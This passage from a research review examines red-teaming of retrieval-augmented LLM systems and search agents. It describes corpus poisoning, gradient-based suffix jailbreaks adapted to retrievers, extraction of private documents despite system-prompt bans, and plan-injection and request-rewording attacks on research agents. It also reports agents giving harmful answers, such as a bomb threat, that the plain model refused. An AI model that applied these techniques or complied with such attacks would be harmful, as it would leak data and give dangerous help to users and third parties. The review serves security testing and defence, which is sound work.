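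In other cases, success depended on how the retriever measured similarity. Phantom, an attack meant to make the system refuse any question containing a chosen trigger, never succeeded on Natural Questions when the retriever used cosine similarity, but succeeded 97% of the time when it used the dot product. The dot product depends on the length of a text's vector as well as its direction, so an attacker can raise the score by making the vector longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length. A tester who tried only one of these settings could have concluded that the attack never works or that it almost always does.

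Most defences did little against attacks that aimed for a false answer. Rewording the user's question before the search left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 62%, and a perplexity filter lowered it only to 60%. The strongest defence, TrustRAG, groups the retrieved texts, discards suspicious ones and lets the generator use its own knowledge. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%, but it often discarded all the retrieved texts even when they were all harmless. In many settings, accuracy fell by more than 20% compared with an undefended system under no attack.

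The attacks were also less effective in conversations, where the system rewrote each new question using the earlier messages. Zhang and colleagues think this changed the query enough that the planted texts no longer matched it. Rewording a single question may have changed the query too little to have the same effect.

### Does a higher rank mean a successful attack?

In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) asked how much an attacker gains by pushing a document up the ranking. For each of 119 questions, they planted one false document and tried several methods to raise its rank. The attacker knew roughly what the user would ask but not the exact wording. The system split documents into chunks and gave six of them to Llama-3-8B.

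The table shows the results when the attacker placed the added text right before the false answer.

| Planted document | Attacker's chunks among the six | Only the false answer | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false document | 1.92 | 19.3% | 18.5% |
| ASC, a gradient-based search | 1.97 | 18.5% | 15.1% |
| PAT, a gradient-based search for more fluent text | 2.14 | 24.4% | 17.6% |
| IDEM, linking sentences from a language model | 2.48 | 37.0% | 16.0% |
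| Query+, a copy of the question | 2.64 | 38.7% | 19.3% |

De Stefano and colleagues conclude that a higher rank doesn't translate into a reliable attack, and that the better methods level off at a success rate of around 40%. Their results support that limit, but they also show that the rate of false answers closely tracked the number of the attacker's chunks that reached the generator. The correlation was about 0.96 across the plain document and the ten attack variants they tested. Getting more text to the generator helped a great deal, but most attempts still failed because the generator usually received the right answer as well. Copying the question could also have helped in two ways, by making the passage more likely to be retrieved and by making the generator more likely to treat it as the answer.

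Splitting the documents caused a failure that a test on whole documents would miss. Query+ fell from 38.7% to 23.5% when the attacker put the copied question at the start of the document instead of next to the false answer. The system could then split the document between the question and the false answer, so the chunk that ranked well might contain nothing false.

Rerankers offered little protection here too. Two of the three that De Stefano and colleagues tried made almost no difference. The third seemed to reduce attacks, but it halved the system's accuracy when nobody was attacking it.

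In their experiment with additional documents, correct documents also made attacks less successful, but by less than in the poisoning benchmark. Across 20 questions using real web pages, six planted documents succeeded about 60% of the time against one correct document and about 45% against four. Unlike the benchmark's correct texts, these pages didn't have the question added as an opening line, which may be why they helped less.

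### What carries over to attacks in the user's question

A suffix in the user's prompt always reaches the generator in the basic pipeline, so these survival rates, including the 50.5% of products that survived retrieval, don't apply to it.

Most of the attacks in this section also try to make a model recommend a product or repeat a false claim, which safety training does little to prevent, whereas GCG has to overcome a refusal. The poor results of gradient-based attacks on a shopping assistant are therefore weak evidence about whether GCG would work against a RAG system, and the strong results of persuasive product reviews don't show that persuasion would get a harmful answer.

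The case for end-to-end testing still applies, since it depends on how the pipeline works and not on the attacker's goal. An and colleagues found that their suffixes became less effective when the system retrieved documents again, as did instruction override. But the CORE attacks became more effective with fresh retrieval. The size and direction of the change depend on how the attack's wording affects the search, so a tester can't correct a frozen-context result by subtracting a standard amount.

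How a reranker would affect query-side attacks is also unclear, because An and colleagues' pipeline didn't have one. The reranker would score passages against the question and suffix together. If the suffix had little effect on the scores, the reranker could move the relevant passages back to the top, provided the retriever had fetched them, and the prompt would then be closer to the one used in the search for the suffix. If the suffix distorted the scores, the prompt could end up further from that one. Recording which passages remain after each stage, with and without the suffix, would show which happens.

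## What must a method made for retrieval systems do?

The text of an attack affects which documents a retrieval system fetches, so a method made for these systems must find text that still works alongside those documents. Nobody appears to have published a method that does this for harmful requests. The closest methods have other goals, such as leaking the corpus, planting false answers or blocking answers to harmless questions, and each solves part of the problem.

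### An objective that includes the retriever

When An and colleagues searched for suffixes with documents in the prompt, they kept the documents fetched by the original question, D₀ = R(q). For a target phrase t, that search minimises

L_frozen(s) = −log p(t | i + D₀ + q + s)

In the deployed system, where D = R(q + s), the loss that matters is

L_live(s) = −log p(t | i + R(q + s) + q + s)

GCG can't follow the suffix's path through R, because its gradients require every step between a token and the loss to respond smoothly to small changes. Retrieval doesn't. *OpenRAG* (2025), a paper on training retrievers, writes it as

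R(q) = argmaxₖ f(q, d), taken over every document d in the corpus

which means scoring every document with f and keeping the k highest.

Suppose the retriever passes the five highest-scoring passages to the model, and the fifth scores 8.10 and the sixth 8.00. A change to the query that raises the sixth score by 0.05 leaves the top five as they were. A change that raises it by 0.11 replaces the fifth passage with the sixth, and the loss jumps. The gradient through the retrieval step is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't be used to find which token would bring in a more helpful passage.

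However, GCG also computes the exact loss of each shortlisted candidate, and a tester could include the retriever in that step. GCG would then account for the suffix's effect on retrieval when choosing the final candidate, though not when making the shortlist.

### Retrieving again during the search

An and colleagues suggest three ways to adapt GCG and AutoDAN. The most direct is to fetch the documents again after each step of the search, which they warn would be slow and might not converge. They ran 250 GCG searches of 1,000 steps each per model, so this would add 250,000 corpus searches per model.

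A made-up case with two suffixes, A and B, shows how the search could fail to converge. The table gives the loss for each suffix with each set of documents.

| | Documents that A fetches | Documents that B fetches |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with suffix A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss with suffix B | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The search starts with A and the documents A fetches. B has a lower loss on those documents, so the search switches to B. The system then fetches B's documents, on which A has the lower loss, so the search switches back. The search can alternate like this forever. Each switch seems to halve the loss, but either suffix would have a loss of 2.0 in real use.

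Fetching documents separately for every candidate before choosing one would prevent this loop, since A and B would both score 2.0. But it would lose much of the benefit of tree attention, which saves work only when candidates share their documents. In the earlier example with 500 candidates, each step would need 500 corpus searches, and the model would process up to 525,000 tokens instead of 26,000. The token count would probably be lower in practice, because many single-token swaps leave the top five documents unchanged and those candidates could still share a prompt. How often that happens is unknown.

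People who train retrievers face a similar problem. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the computation needed to run retrieval inside the training loop as a key challenge and uses approximations to keep it manageable.

Literature searches found no test of An and colleagues' three proposals on requests that a model should refuse. The closest work on repeated retrieval is *InceptionRAG* (2026), an attack that plants passages in the corpus to make the system give a chosen answer. While searching for a suffix that works, the attacker sends the question together with two malicious passages, and the system retrieves further documents from its clean corpus before answering. The attacker uses the answer to judge whether the current suffix works. Retrieval therefore runs throughout the search, but the malicious passages reach the generator as part of the query.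 The attacker adds them to the corpus only at the end, so the feedback can't show whether the retriever would have picked them.

### Penalising changes in the documents

An and colleagues' second proposal is a penalty that keeps the retrieved documents stable. They give no formula, but a simple version would be

L_stable(s) = L_frozen(s) + λ · V(s)

where V(s) is the share of the original documents that the suffix pushes out, and λ sets how heavily that counts. The table applies it to three invented suffixes in a system that retrieves five documents.

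| Suffix | Loss with the original documents | Documents replaced | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4 of 5 | **0.2** | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | **1.0** | 2.6 |
| C | 2.0 | 0 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

With no penalty, the search picks A, which gives the target phrase an 82% probability on documents that the system mostly won't fetch. With λ at 10, it picks C, which leaves retrieval unchanged but gives the phrase only a 14% probability. It picks B for any λ between about 0.67 and 7.

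The table can't show which λ is best, because it doesn't give each suffix's loss on the documents it actually fetches. Suffix A might still work on the four new paragraphs it fetches. A tester would have to compare several values of λ in end-to-end tests, preferably on requests not used to choose λ.

This penalty also changes in jumps, since a document is either in the top five or out of it. A smoother version could use the gap between the scores of the original documents and that of the highest-scoring other document. With a dense retriever, that gap has a useful gradient. *DeRAG* uses a similar score gap for the opposite purpose, to pull a wrong document into the results.

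A more basic objection is that a real attacker has no reason to keep the retrieved documents the same. Relevant documents make some models more willing to answer harmful questions, so the most effective suffix might be one that retrieves more of them. The penalty steers the search away from such suffixes. A successful search would still prove that the system has a weakness, but a failed one would be little evidence that attackers who let the documents change would also fail.

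*AIP* (2025) includes a related stability term in its attack on the instructions that accompany users' questions. Its genetic search favours instructions that retrieve planted documents for questions on a chosen topic but still retrieve the normal documents for other questions, so that nobody notices the change. A jailbreak search would instead need stability on the attacked question itself.

### One suffix for many document sets

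The remaining proposal is to optimise a suffix for many sets of documents at once:

L_many(s) = (1/n) Σ −log p(t | i + Dⱼ + q + s), summing over the sets D₁ to Dₙ

This targets overfitting, and the tester can fetch all the sets in advance, so the search needs no retriever. Using ten sets would multiply the model's work by ten, to 260,000 tokens per step in the earlier example. That is about half the worst case for fetching documents for every candidate.

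The choice of document sets would matter a lot. Random paragraphs might differ too much from what the system will fetch, and the results for slight rewordings of the question might be too similar to one another. Documents that the system fetched for earlier suffixes could work better. The tester could optimise on some of these sets and hold back the rest, and the difference in success between the two groups would directly measure overfitting.

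A suffix that has to work with every document set may be weaker on each, or the search may find none at all. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with planted documents, since a single text can't easily resemble many different questions. It sorts the questions into groups and optimises one text for each group. A jailbreak tester could likewise build a few suffixes per request, each for a different kind of document set, and count the jailbreak as successful if any of them works.

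*MARAGE* (2025) comes close to this approach. It optimises one suffix over a whole dataset, on one or more models, to make a RAG system repeat the documents it retrieves. A universal suffix suits that task because the desired behaviour is the same whatever the documents contain. The contents matter more for a harmful request, because the model may decline when the documents don't help.

This proposal looks the most practical of the three because it avoids both the changing target that repeated retrieval creates and the artificial restriction that the penalty imposes. However, this judgement is based only on the proposals' drawbacks, since there are no results to compare.

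### Separating the search from the instruction

Another approach is to use different parts of the user's text for different purposes. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Secret, a method for making a RAG system repeat its private documents word for word. One part of each prompt is a retrieval trigger, ordinary text meant to bring up documents that the attacker hasn't seen. The rest is an instruction to repeat whatever the system retrieved, reworded so that the model won't refuse. Secret settles the wording of the instruction first, then changes only the trigger from query to query.

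This split occurs because a dense retriever turns the entire prompt into one vector. A long role-playing story has its own subject, which pulls the vector away from the subject of the trigger. If the vector were a plain average over tokens, a 20-token trigger would contribute half of it next to a 20-token suffix, but only 9% next to a 200-token story. Real encoders don't average so evenly, but the trigger's influence should still shrink as the other text grows. Nonsense text causes a different problem, because its vector tends to lie far from those of real documents.

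The attacker in this study is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the replies. One language model searches for the instruction by proposing three rewordings per round, and another scores the target's responses. The attacker uses the best wording found after at most 20 rounds, or about 60 queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the early attempts, which left nothing to improve on, so He and colleagues started from a wording developed on a model that was easier to attack.

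The test of Secret used a corpus of 1,000 entries from a medical dataset, and the system prompt included instructions not to disclose the documents. The system retrieved ten documents per query, so an attack needed at least 100 queries to retrieve them all, and each attack was allowed 300. The table compares how much of the corpus Secret extracted with how much a version of GCG adapted to the task did.

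| Generator | Secret | Adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.4% | 10.3% |

Both the instruction and the trigger contributed. In a further test on GPT-4o mini, a plain instruction with random text as the trigger extracted nothing, because the model refused every time. Rewording the instruction raised the share extracted to 32.5%, and choosing triggers based on the documents already found raised it to 54.2%. Secret also worked with five prompt templates, which matters because a developer's template is usually hidden.

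These results don't show how much of GCG's failure came from disturbed retrieval. Most of the models refused in the majority of cases, so those attempts would have failed with any documents. When the system prompt didn't forbid disclosure, the adapted GCG extracted between 6.0% and 29.5%.

A harmful request is also harder to split into a trigger and an instruction, because the same words steer the search and specify what the model should write. In Secret, the trigger can be about anything, since the instruction applies to whatever the search returns. A tester could still keep the added text short, avoid giving it a subject of its own, and check that the search returns the original documents, but whether that would be enough to preserve a jailbreak is untested.

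### Using the gradients of both models

The gradient problem is easier for corpus-side attacks. The attacker's text is in a document, not in the question, so the other documents' scores stay the same and the attacker only has to move one document up the ranking.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use this to extend GCG to the retriever. Their method tunes a short sequence inside a planted document so that the system gives a chosen false answer. It minimises

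L = (1 − α) · I · L_gen + α · L_ret

L_ret is the negative similarity between the document and the question, so it falls as the match improves. L_gen is the negative log probability of the false answer, given the retrieved documents. The factor I is 1 if the planted document is in the top k and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between retrieval and generation. The method raises α when the planted document has little or no lead over the best ordinary one.

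The similarity score changes smoothly even though the top-k choice doesn't, so the score's gradient can guide the search. But the retriever and the generator split text into different tokens, so their gradients don't match token for token. Joint-GCG translates the retriever's gradients into the generator's vocabulary, spreads them over individual characters, and averages them over the generator's tokens.

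Under the published formula, a document's total loss can fall when it drops out of the top k, because L_gen is never negative and is counted only for retrieved documents. With α at 0.5, a retrieved document with L_gen of 2 and a similarity of 0.8 has a loss of 0.6. If its similarity falls to 0.7 and it is no longer retrieved, the loss drops to −0.35, which counts as an improvement. This seems to have done little harm, since the planted documents were in the top k at least 99% of the time. Giving unretrieved documents a high loss would remove the problem.

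Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5 percentage points over earlier methods and a maximum of 25. The table shows four of their 12 combinations of dataset, retriever and generator. LIAR is an earlier attack that tunes its text first for the retriever and then for the generator.

| Dataset, retriever, generator | GCG documents retrieved | GCG success | LIAR success | Joint-GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
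| Natural Questions, Contriever, Qwen2-7B | 72.0% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| MS MARCO, BGE, Qwen2-7B | 73.3% | 67.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 94.3% | 90.3% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| Natural Questions, BGE, Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 93.0% |

Joint-GCG's 25-point gain is over plain GCG. Its gain over the better of the two rival methods in each combination is at most 9 points and averages about 2.4. Joint-GCG improved most on GCG where GCG's documents often missed the top k, and barely improved on it where the retriever already found nearly all of them. Including the retriever in the objective therefore fixed the retrieval failure it was meant to fix.

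It didn't make the attack robust to different documents. With Contriever and Llama-3-8B, success on MS MARCO fell from 94% to 62% when the search used a simulated corpus written by GPT-4o mini instead of the real search results. Planted text with no optimisation succeeded 51% of the time in the same setup, so about three-quarters of the benefit of optimising disappeared. This resembles the loss An and colleagues saw in suffixes tuned on one set of documents and tested on another.

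Testers who use plain GCG on a corpus may misjudge the risk. *EmoRAG* (2025) reports that GCG text planted in a corpus performed poorly, mainly because it didn't resemble the question. *EcoSafeRAG* (2025), which proposes a defence, placed GCG documents directly into the candidate pool, on the grounds that attacks designed for RAG were resource-intensive and had no public code. Code for one such attack, Joint-GCG, is now public.

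### Preparing for splits and rewording

Even a document tuned for both models can fail if the system splits the planted text between two chunks, or if users phrase their questions in ways the attacker didn't predict.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write planted text that still works when the question is reworded or the text is split into chunks. During training, the model earns a reward when its text resembles the question, leads a stand-in generator to the false answer, and reads fluently. The text also has to work for several rewordings of the question. To imitate chunking, the training program cuts each text at a random point and rewards the model for the better half.

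The retrieval reward combines word overlap with similarity under three encoders. Training on a single encoder mostly helped against systems that used the same one, while training on all three also helped against retrievers not among the three.

On questions about the Harry Potter books, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time against a system with Llama-3-8B, compared with 54% for the next best attack, AuthChain. When Hu and colleagues reworded the questions, Confundo's success rate fell by 7%, while those of the other attacks, including Joint-GCG, fell by 40–50%. With other generators, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Confundo's success rate stayed between 86% and 92%. A reranker lowered it to 78%.

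Confundo suggests that training on varied conditions can work in a RAG system, which is the idea behind optimising a suffix for many document sets. But its training varied the phrasing, the encoder and where the text was cut, not the competing documents. The stand-in generator was given only the planted text. The attack still worked in tests where the generator was also given ordinary documents, perhaps because a short, direct statement of a false fact depends less on the surrounding text than a jailbreak suffix does.

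### Building an attack on a stand-in system

Many testers can't inspect the system they want to test, so they need attacks they can build on one system and use on another. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an attack designed for retrieval can transfer between models. Its method, TabooRAG, plants a document that makes the system refuse a harmless question. The document presents the subject of the question as legally restricted, dangerous or otherwise sensitive, so the model's safety training leads it to refuse even though the document contains no instruction to do so.

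TabooRAG never contacts the target system. A language model drafts a document, and a stand-in retriever checks that it ranks near the top among invented competing documents. A stand-in generator then answers the question, and a judge decides whether the answer is a refusal. If the document fails either test, the language model tries again with a record of what went wrong.

Li and colleagues built documents on each of nine models and tested them on all nine, using questions from Natural Questions that the system could answer without an attack. On average, the documents caused refusals 70.5% of the time on the model they were built on and 63.3% of the time on the other eight. Documents built on Llama-3-8B caused refusals on GPT-5.2 in 83.3% of cases, more often than on Llama-3-8B.

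Changes to the retriever did little to stop the attack. Planted documents built on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded against GPT-5.2 76.3% of the time with a dense retriever. Adding BM25, a reranker or both left the success rate between 75.9% and 89.8%. Some of these additions helped the attacker because they ranked the planted document higher.

This is good evidence that plain-language text can still work when the retriever, reranker and generator all change. It is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks. TabooRAG works because safety-trained models refuse similar things, so their training helps the attacker. A jailbreak has to overcome that training, and models may differ more in how their safety training fails than in which subjects it covers.

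### What testers can do without access to the model

Testers without access to a system's internals have one advantage over those who use gradients: each query they send to the live system runs retrieval again, so the reply reflects the documents retrieved for the attack text. A black-box search therefore optimizes L_live rather than L_frozen, even if the tester never sees the retriever.

The difficulty is the number of queries. GCG with 500 candidates per step and 1,000 steps would need 500,000 queries for a single request, which no outside tester could send. Searches in which a language model rewrites the prompt need far fewer; Secret uses about 60. These searches also need informative feedback, and a tester can't tell from a bare refusal whether the model recognised the attack or merely received unhelpful documents. Many systems cite their sources, and the tester can often distinguish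 the two cases by recording the citations.

If even 60 queries are too many, the tester can develop attacks on a stand-in system, as TabooRAG and Confundo do. Varying the stand-in's retriever, template and documents would make sense, since the real ones are unknown. Success on the stand-in doesn't show how well the attacks will work on the target, so the tester should save some queries for a final test there.

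Simple attacks are also worth trying first. When De Stefano and colleagues tested planted documents, two unoptimised documents did as well as one optimised document. Without this comparison, a tester can't tell whether an elaborate search has added anything.

None of these studies applies a black-box search to harmful requests on a RAG system with a clean corpus, although the tools for it exist. *MIRROR* (2026), which searches for attacks within a fixed number of queries, similarly argues that existing tests either ignore retrieval or depend on handwritten attacks. The results in *Can It Reach the Generator?* suggest that planted documents should use natural text that stays close to the user's likely question and remains effective at every stage of the pipeline.

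## Does the answer change when the model runs its own searches?

The answer changes in part. A model that writes its own search queries can leave an adversarial suffix out of them, which removes the only cause researchers have isolated for these attacks failing in fixed pipelines. But the suffix then has to keep working over several steps, and there is little evidence that it does. Jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer better. Even without a jailbreak, many of these systems answer harmful requests that the same model refuses when it has no search.

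A language model that runs its own searches is usually called an agent. It decides when to use tools, such as a search engine or web browser, and what to do with the results.

### The model writes the query

In the pipeline that An and colleagues tested, the retriever received everything the user typed, so D = R(q + s). A search agent adds a step. The model reads the user's prompt and writes a query u₁, and the search engine sees only that query:

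u₁ = G(i + q + s)

D₁ = R(u₁)

The model then reads D₁ and either answers or writes another query, which depends on everything so far. After n searches, the answer is

r = G(i + q + s + u₁ + D₁ + … + uₙ + Dₙ)

Suppose a user asks about the history of car chases and adds a GCG suffix. The model would probably search for something like "history of police car chases" and leave out the gibberish. The search engine then never receives the rare word fragment that could have dominated a BM25 search, so the results stay close to those for the original question. AutoDAN's readable suffixes might disrupt the search more, because the model could mistake them for part of the request and include them in the query.

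The other likely causes of failure may get worse when the model runs its own searches. GCG suffixes work mostly through the closing markers, and in An and colleagues' pipeline the suffix sits right next to them. In an agent, the web pages usually arrive after the user's message and separate the suffix from the final answer. That distance could weaken the attack, though Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test this. An agent also often begins by calling a search tool, so a suffix tuned to produce "Here is" is optimized for words that shouldn't appear until several steps later.

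Live pages also make the attacker's job harder, because two runs of the same agent can issue different queries and retrieve different pages. Early differences can also grow. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a hostile document read early can redirect the rest of an agent's research, since later queries depend on earlier reading. A harmless but irrelevant page could presumably derail an attack in the same way.

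The number of steps can help or hinder an attack. Suppose an agent calls the model four times and an adversarial suffix has an 80% chance of working at each call. The suffix works at all four calls only 41% of the time. But if the agent splits a harmful request into four subtasks that each look innocent, and the model refuses each one only 5% of the time, the whole request gets through 81% of the time without a suffix.

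An agent may also not search at all. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models a retrieval tool and a set of harmful requests. Ten of the models used the tool for at least 5% of the requests, and six used it for at least 26.7%. A fixed pipeline retrieves documents for every request, so test results from one may not apply to an agent that refuses before searching.

### Agents refuse less often

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared plain models with agents that could decide whether to search. It tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini in up to eight configurations each: the plain model, a version with its refusals removed, and three agents, each with and without safety prompts. One agent searched Wikipedia and two searched the open web. The safety prompts told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a query and to check its answer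 afterwards.

Two of the four benchmarks covered bias and two covered harmful requests. The table shows how often each model refused requests from SafeArena, one of the benchmarks on harmful requests. Both agents in the table use the same software.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
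| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-V0.3 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The average refusal rate fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with the web. Safety prompts raised the web agent's rate to 70%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss. The other web agent recovered nearly two-thirds of its loss. The effect varied a lot between models. In this agent, the prompts restored most of the lost refusals in Llama and GPT-4o-mini but did nothing for Qwen and Mistral. The margins of error are mostly between 6 and 12 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

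Yu and colleagues claim that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than models with no safety training and no retrieval. Some of their bias results support this, but on both harm benchmarks every agent refused more often than the uncensored version of its model.

Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of retrieval with Llama-3.2-3B. A single search that returned one document caused most of the loss in refusals, and four rounds of searching with ten documents each added little. Better queries tripled the share of relevant documents found but didn't restore the refusals or weaken them further. They conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text makes a model less safe.

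The single-document agent differed from the plain model in its instructions as well as its document, so the document may not fully explain the difference in their behavior. Yu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to retrieve and answer might crowd out safety training. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, pages on unrelated topics left harm scores near those of the plain model, so not all retrieved text weakens refusals.

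### Is it the search or the agent?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, tried to separate the two. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to WebThinker, an open-source deep research agent running on the reasoning model QwQ-32B. A deep research agent plans an investigation, searches the web many times and writes a long report.

They measured two things. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and a scoring system of their own, DeepREJECT, rated how much harm the reply could do:

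Score = R · W · (0.5K + 0.5F)

R is 0 for a full refusal and 1 otherwise. W rates the danger of the request itself from 0 to 5. K measures how valuable the information is, and F measures how far it serves the user's harmful purpose, each from 0 to 1. For a request with a W of 4, a reply with a K of 0.8 and an F of 0.6 would score 2.8.

The table shows what happened as they added parts of the agent to the plain model.

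| Setup | Requests not refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain QwQ-32B | 7% | 0.01 |
| Research role, no web access | 16% | 1.70 |
| Research role and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
| The same, with long examples | 23% | 1.96 |
| Full agent | 42% | 2.31 |

Web access raised the share of requests that the model didn't refuse by only 3 percentage points. The full agent, which divides the work among several roles and steps, raised it far more. When Chen and colleagues switched off the full agent's searches, its refusals barely changed but its harm score fell from 2.31 to 1.71. So in this agent, searching mainly made the reports more useful to a wrongdoer, while dividing up the work made the model refuse less often.

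A separate test supports this. The model failed to refuse about 10% of harmful questions when asked directly, and 13% to 22% when the prompt also gave it a role such as planner or web explorer. When Chen and colleagues turned the questions into concrete tasks for those roles, the rate rose to between 51% and 76%, and was highest for the role that writes the report. Part of this increase could be because the tasks looked less harmful than the original questions.

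The table's refusal rates and harm scores are hard to reconcile. If every refusal scored 0 and every other reply scored the maximum of 5, a model that refused 84% of requests would average only 0.8, yet the second row shows 1.70. The harm scorer must have treated as answers many replies that the refusal judge counted as refusals, perhaps because they opened with a warning and then gave information. The 7% in the first row also seems to come from matching refusal keywords, since the refusal judge elsewhere gives the plain model 0%. The order of the rows is probably right, but the exact differences between them are unreliable.

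### Fetching a page as a commitment

Nawal and colleagues instead held the source fixed. Every prompt named a web page, so the model didn't write a query or choose from results. They collected 1,405 real pages for 320 harmful requests and sorted the pages by stance, from those that argued against the act to those that helped with it. They gave eight open models the same pages in different ways and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

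| How the model got the page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Fetched with a tool before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |
| Fetched with a tool in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |

Most of the increase came from having the page, and the last 0.2 points came from fetching it in response to the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has fetched something for it. Adding a harmless turn produced only about a third of the benefit of fetching the page first, so the second chance to refuse can't explain the whole effect. The effect appeared in seven of the eight open models and five of the six closed ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed a large effect in the opposite direction.

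When models read pages that argued against a harmful act, much of the harmful content in their answers came from the models themselves. Qwen2.5-14B refused when asked to write a bomb threat. It wrote a detailed one after reading a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building and reporting incidents, although the page contained nothing like it. In answers like this, the harmful details were often missing from the page and closer to what the model writes when its safety training has been removed. When Nawal and colleagues masked the page's subject-specific words but kept its disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing.

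This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that web access had little effect on a model's willingness to answer. The difference may come mostly from the measures used. Relevant pages raised a graded harm score in both studies, while the 3-point change in Chen and colleagues' table counts only refusals. The difference may also depend on the model, since Nawal and colleagues' results varied so much between models.

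Shortening the pages didn't remove the effect. The harm score was still 0.58 points above the plain model's with summaries instead of full pages, and 0.88 points above with only the best-matching passages. A safety filter that saw the request and the page together blocked 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When a neutral instruction to summarise the page replaced the harmful request, the filter blocked only 35.0% of the same pages. This is particularly worrying for agents, because an agent that divides its work may give the filter a neutral subtask of this kind.

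Developers could instead try to train models to search more safely. Nawal and colleagues cite work by Zhan and colleagues (2025) that adjusts the training reward according to the queries a model writes. Training is worth examining because reinforcement learning, a common way to teach a model to search, can weaken the safety behaviour the model learned earlier, according to the 2026 survey of research agents. But a model that always wrote safe queries could still give a harmful answer, since even a page of warnings can prompt one.

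### Chat jailbreaks against browser agents

The best evidence that attacks made for chat also work on agents is now rather old. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) built a set of 100 harmful tasks on real and imitation websites for agents that operate a web browser. They report that jailbreaks designed for chat "transfer effectively" to these agents.

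*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises results in which the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 12% in chat and 74% when the browser agent received the request directly. Combining several attacks raised it to 100%. Most of the rise therefore occurred without a jailbreak, and a developer who saw only the 100% figure might wrongly credit the attacks with the 74% of tasks that succeeded without them.

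The attacks still worked on most of the requests that the GPT-4o agent refused when asked directly. It refused 26 of the 100 tasks, but attempted 98 when people rewrote the requests by hand, so the rewrites must have worked on at least 24 of the 26, or 92%. This is nearly the reverse of what An and colleagues found when they attacked only requests that the system had refused. The agent built on o1-preview, a reasoning model, was harder to break, attempting 63 of the tasks.

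The two findings are compatible. A human rewrite in plain language keeps its meaning whatever surrounds it, whereas a suffix may depend on the exact text around it. A browser agent also gets its task directly from the user and reads whatever page it is on, with no retriever to match the attack text against a corpus. The harm lies in actions, such as sending an email, that chat-based safety training may hardly cover.

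*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025) identifies three features that make web agents easier to misuse: the user's request goes into the system prompt, the model generates its actions over several steps, and it processes a running record of what it has seen and done. The agent in the study complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks that the standalone model always refused. None of the three features is retrieval in the sense of fetching documents to answer a question, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that how an agent is organised matters more than its access to the web.

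In a newer review with experiments, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine jailbreak attacks in a common agent framework on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that refusing plain harmful requests doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a jailbreak. They also found agents that gave safe final answers but were unsafe in their planning, memory or tool use. A tester who reads only the last message would miss those failures, and a filter on the final answer would come too late to stop an agent from sending an email or running code.

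### Attacks written for research agents

Chen and colleagues designed two attacks. Intent Hijack uses a language model to reword a harmful request as an academic research question. Plan Injection replaces the agent's research plan with one that calls for more specific detail and leaves out ethical warnings, so the attacker must be able to alter the plan. Each cell in the table gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that the system didn't refuse, followed by the average harm score. MiroFlow is a second open-source agent.

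| System | Plain model, asked directly | Agent, asked directly | Plan Injection | Intent Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 0%, 0.01 | 42%, 2.31 | 42%, 2.31 | 95%, 2.28 |
| MiroFlow, QwQ-32B | 0%, 0.01 | 16%, 2.03 | 65%, 2.99 | 97%, 2.17 |
| WebThinker, GPT-5.4 | 0%, 1.69 | 10%, 1.99 | 10%, 1.94 | 51%, 2.27 |

Rewording the request nearly eliminated refusals in the two agents built on QwQ-32B and raised compliance fivefold with GPT-5.4, the newest model in the table. It changed the harm score much less, and hardly at all in WebThinker with QwQ-32B. A request worded as academic research may well get a more academic and less usable answer. The two measures are also inconsistent in GPT-5.4's results, since a model that refused everything should have scored zero, not 1.69.

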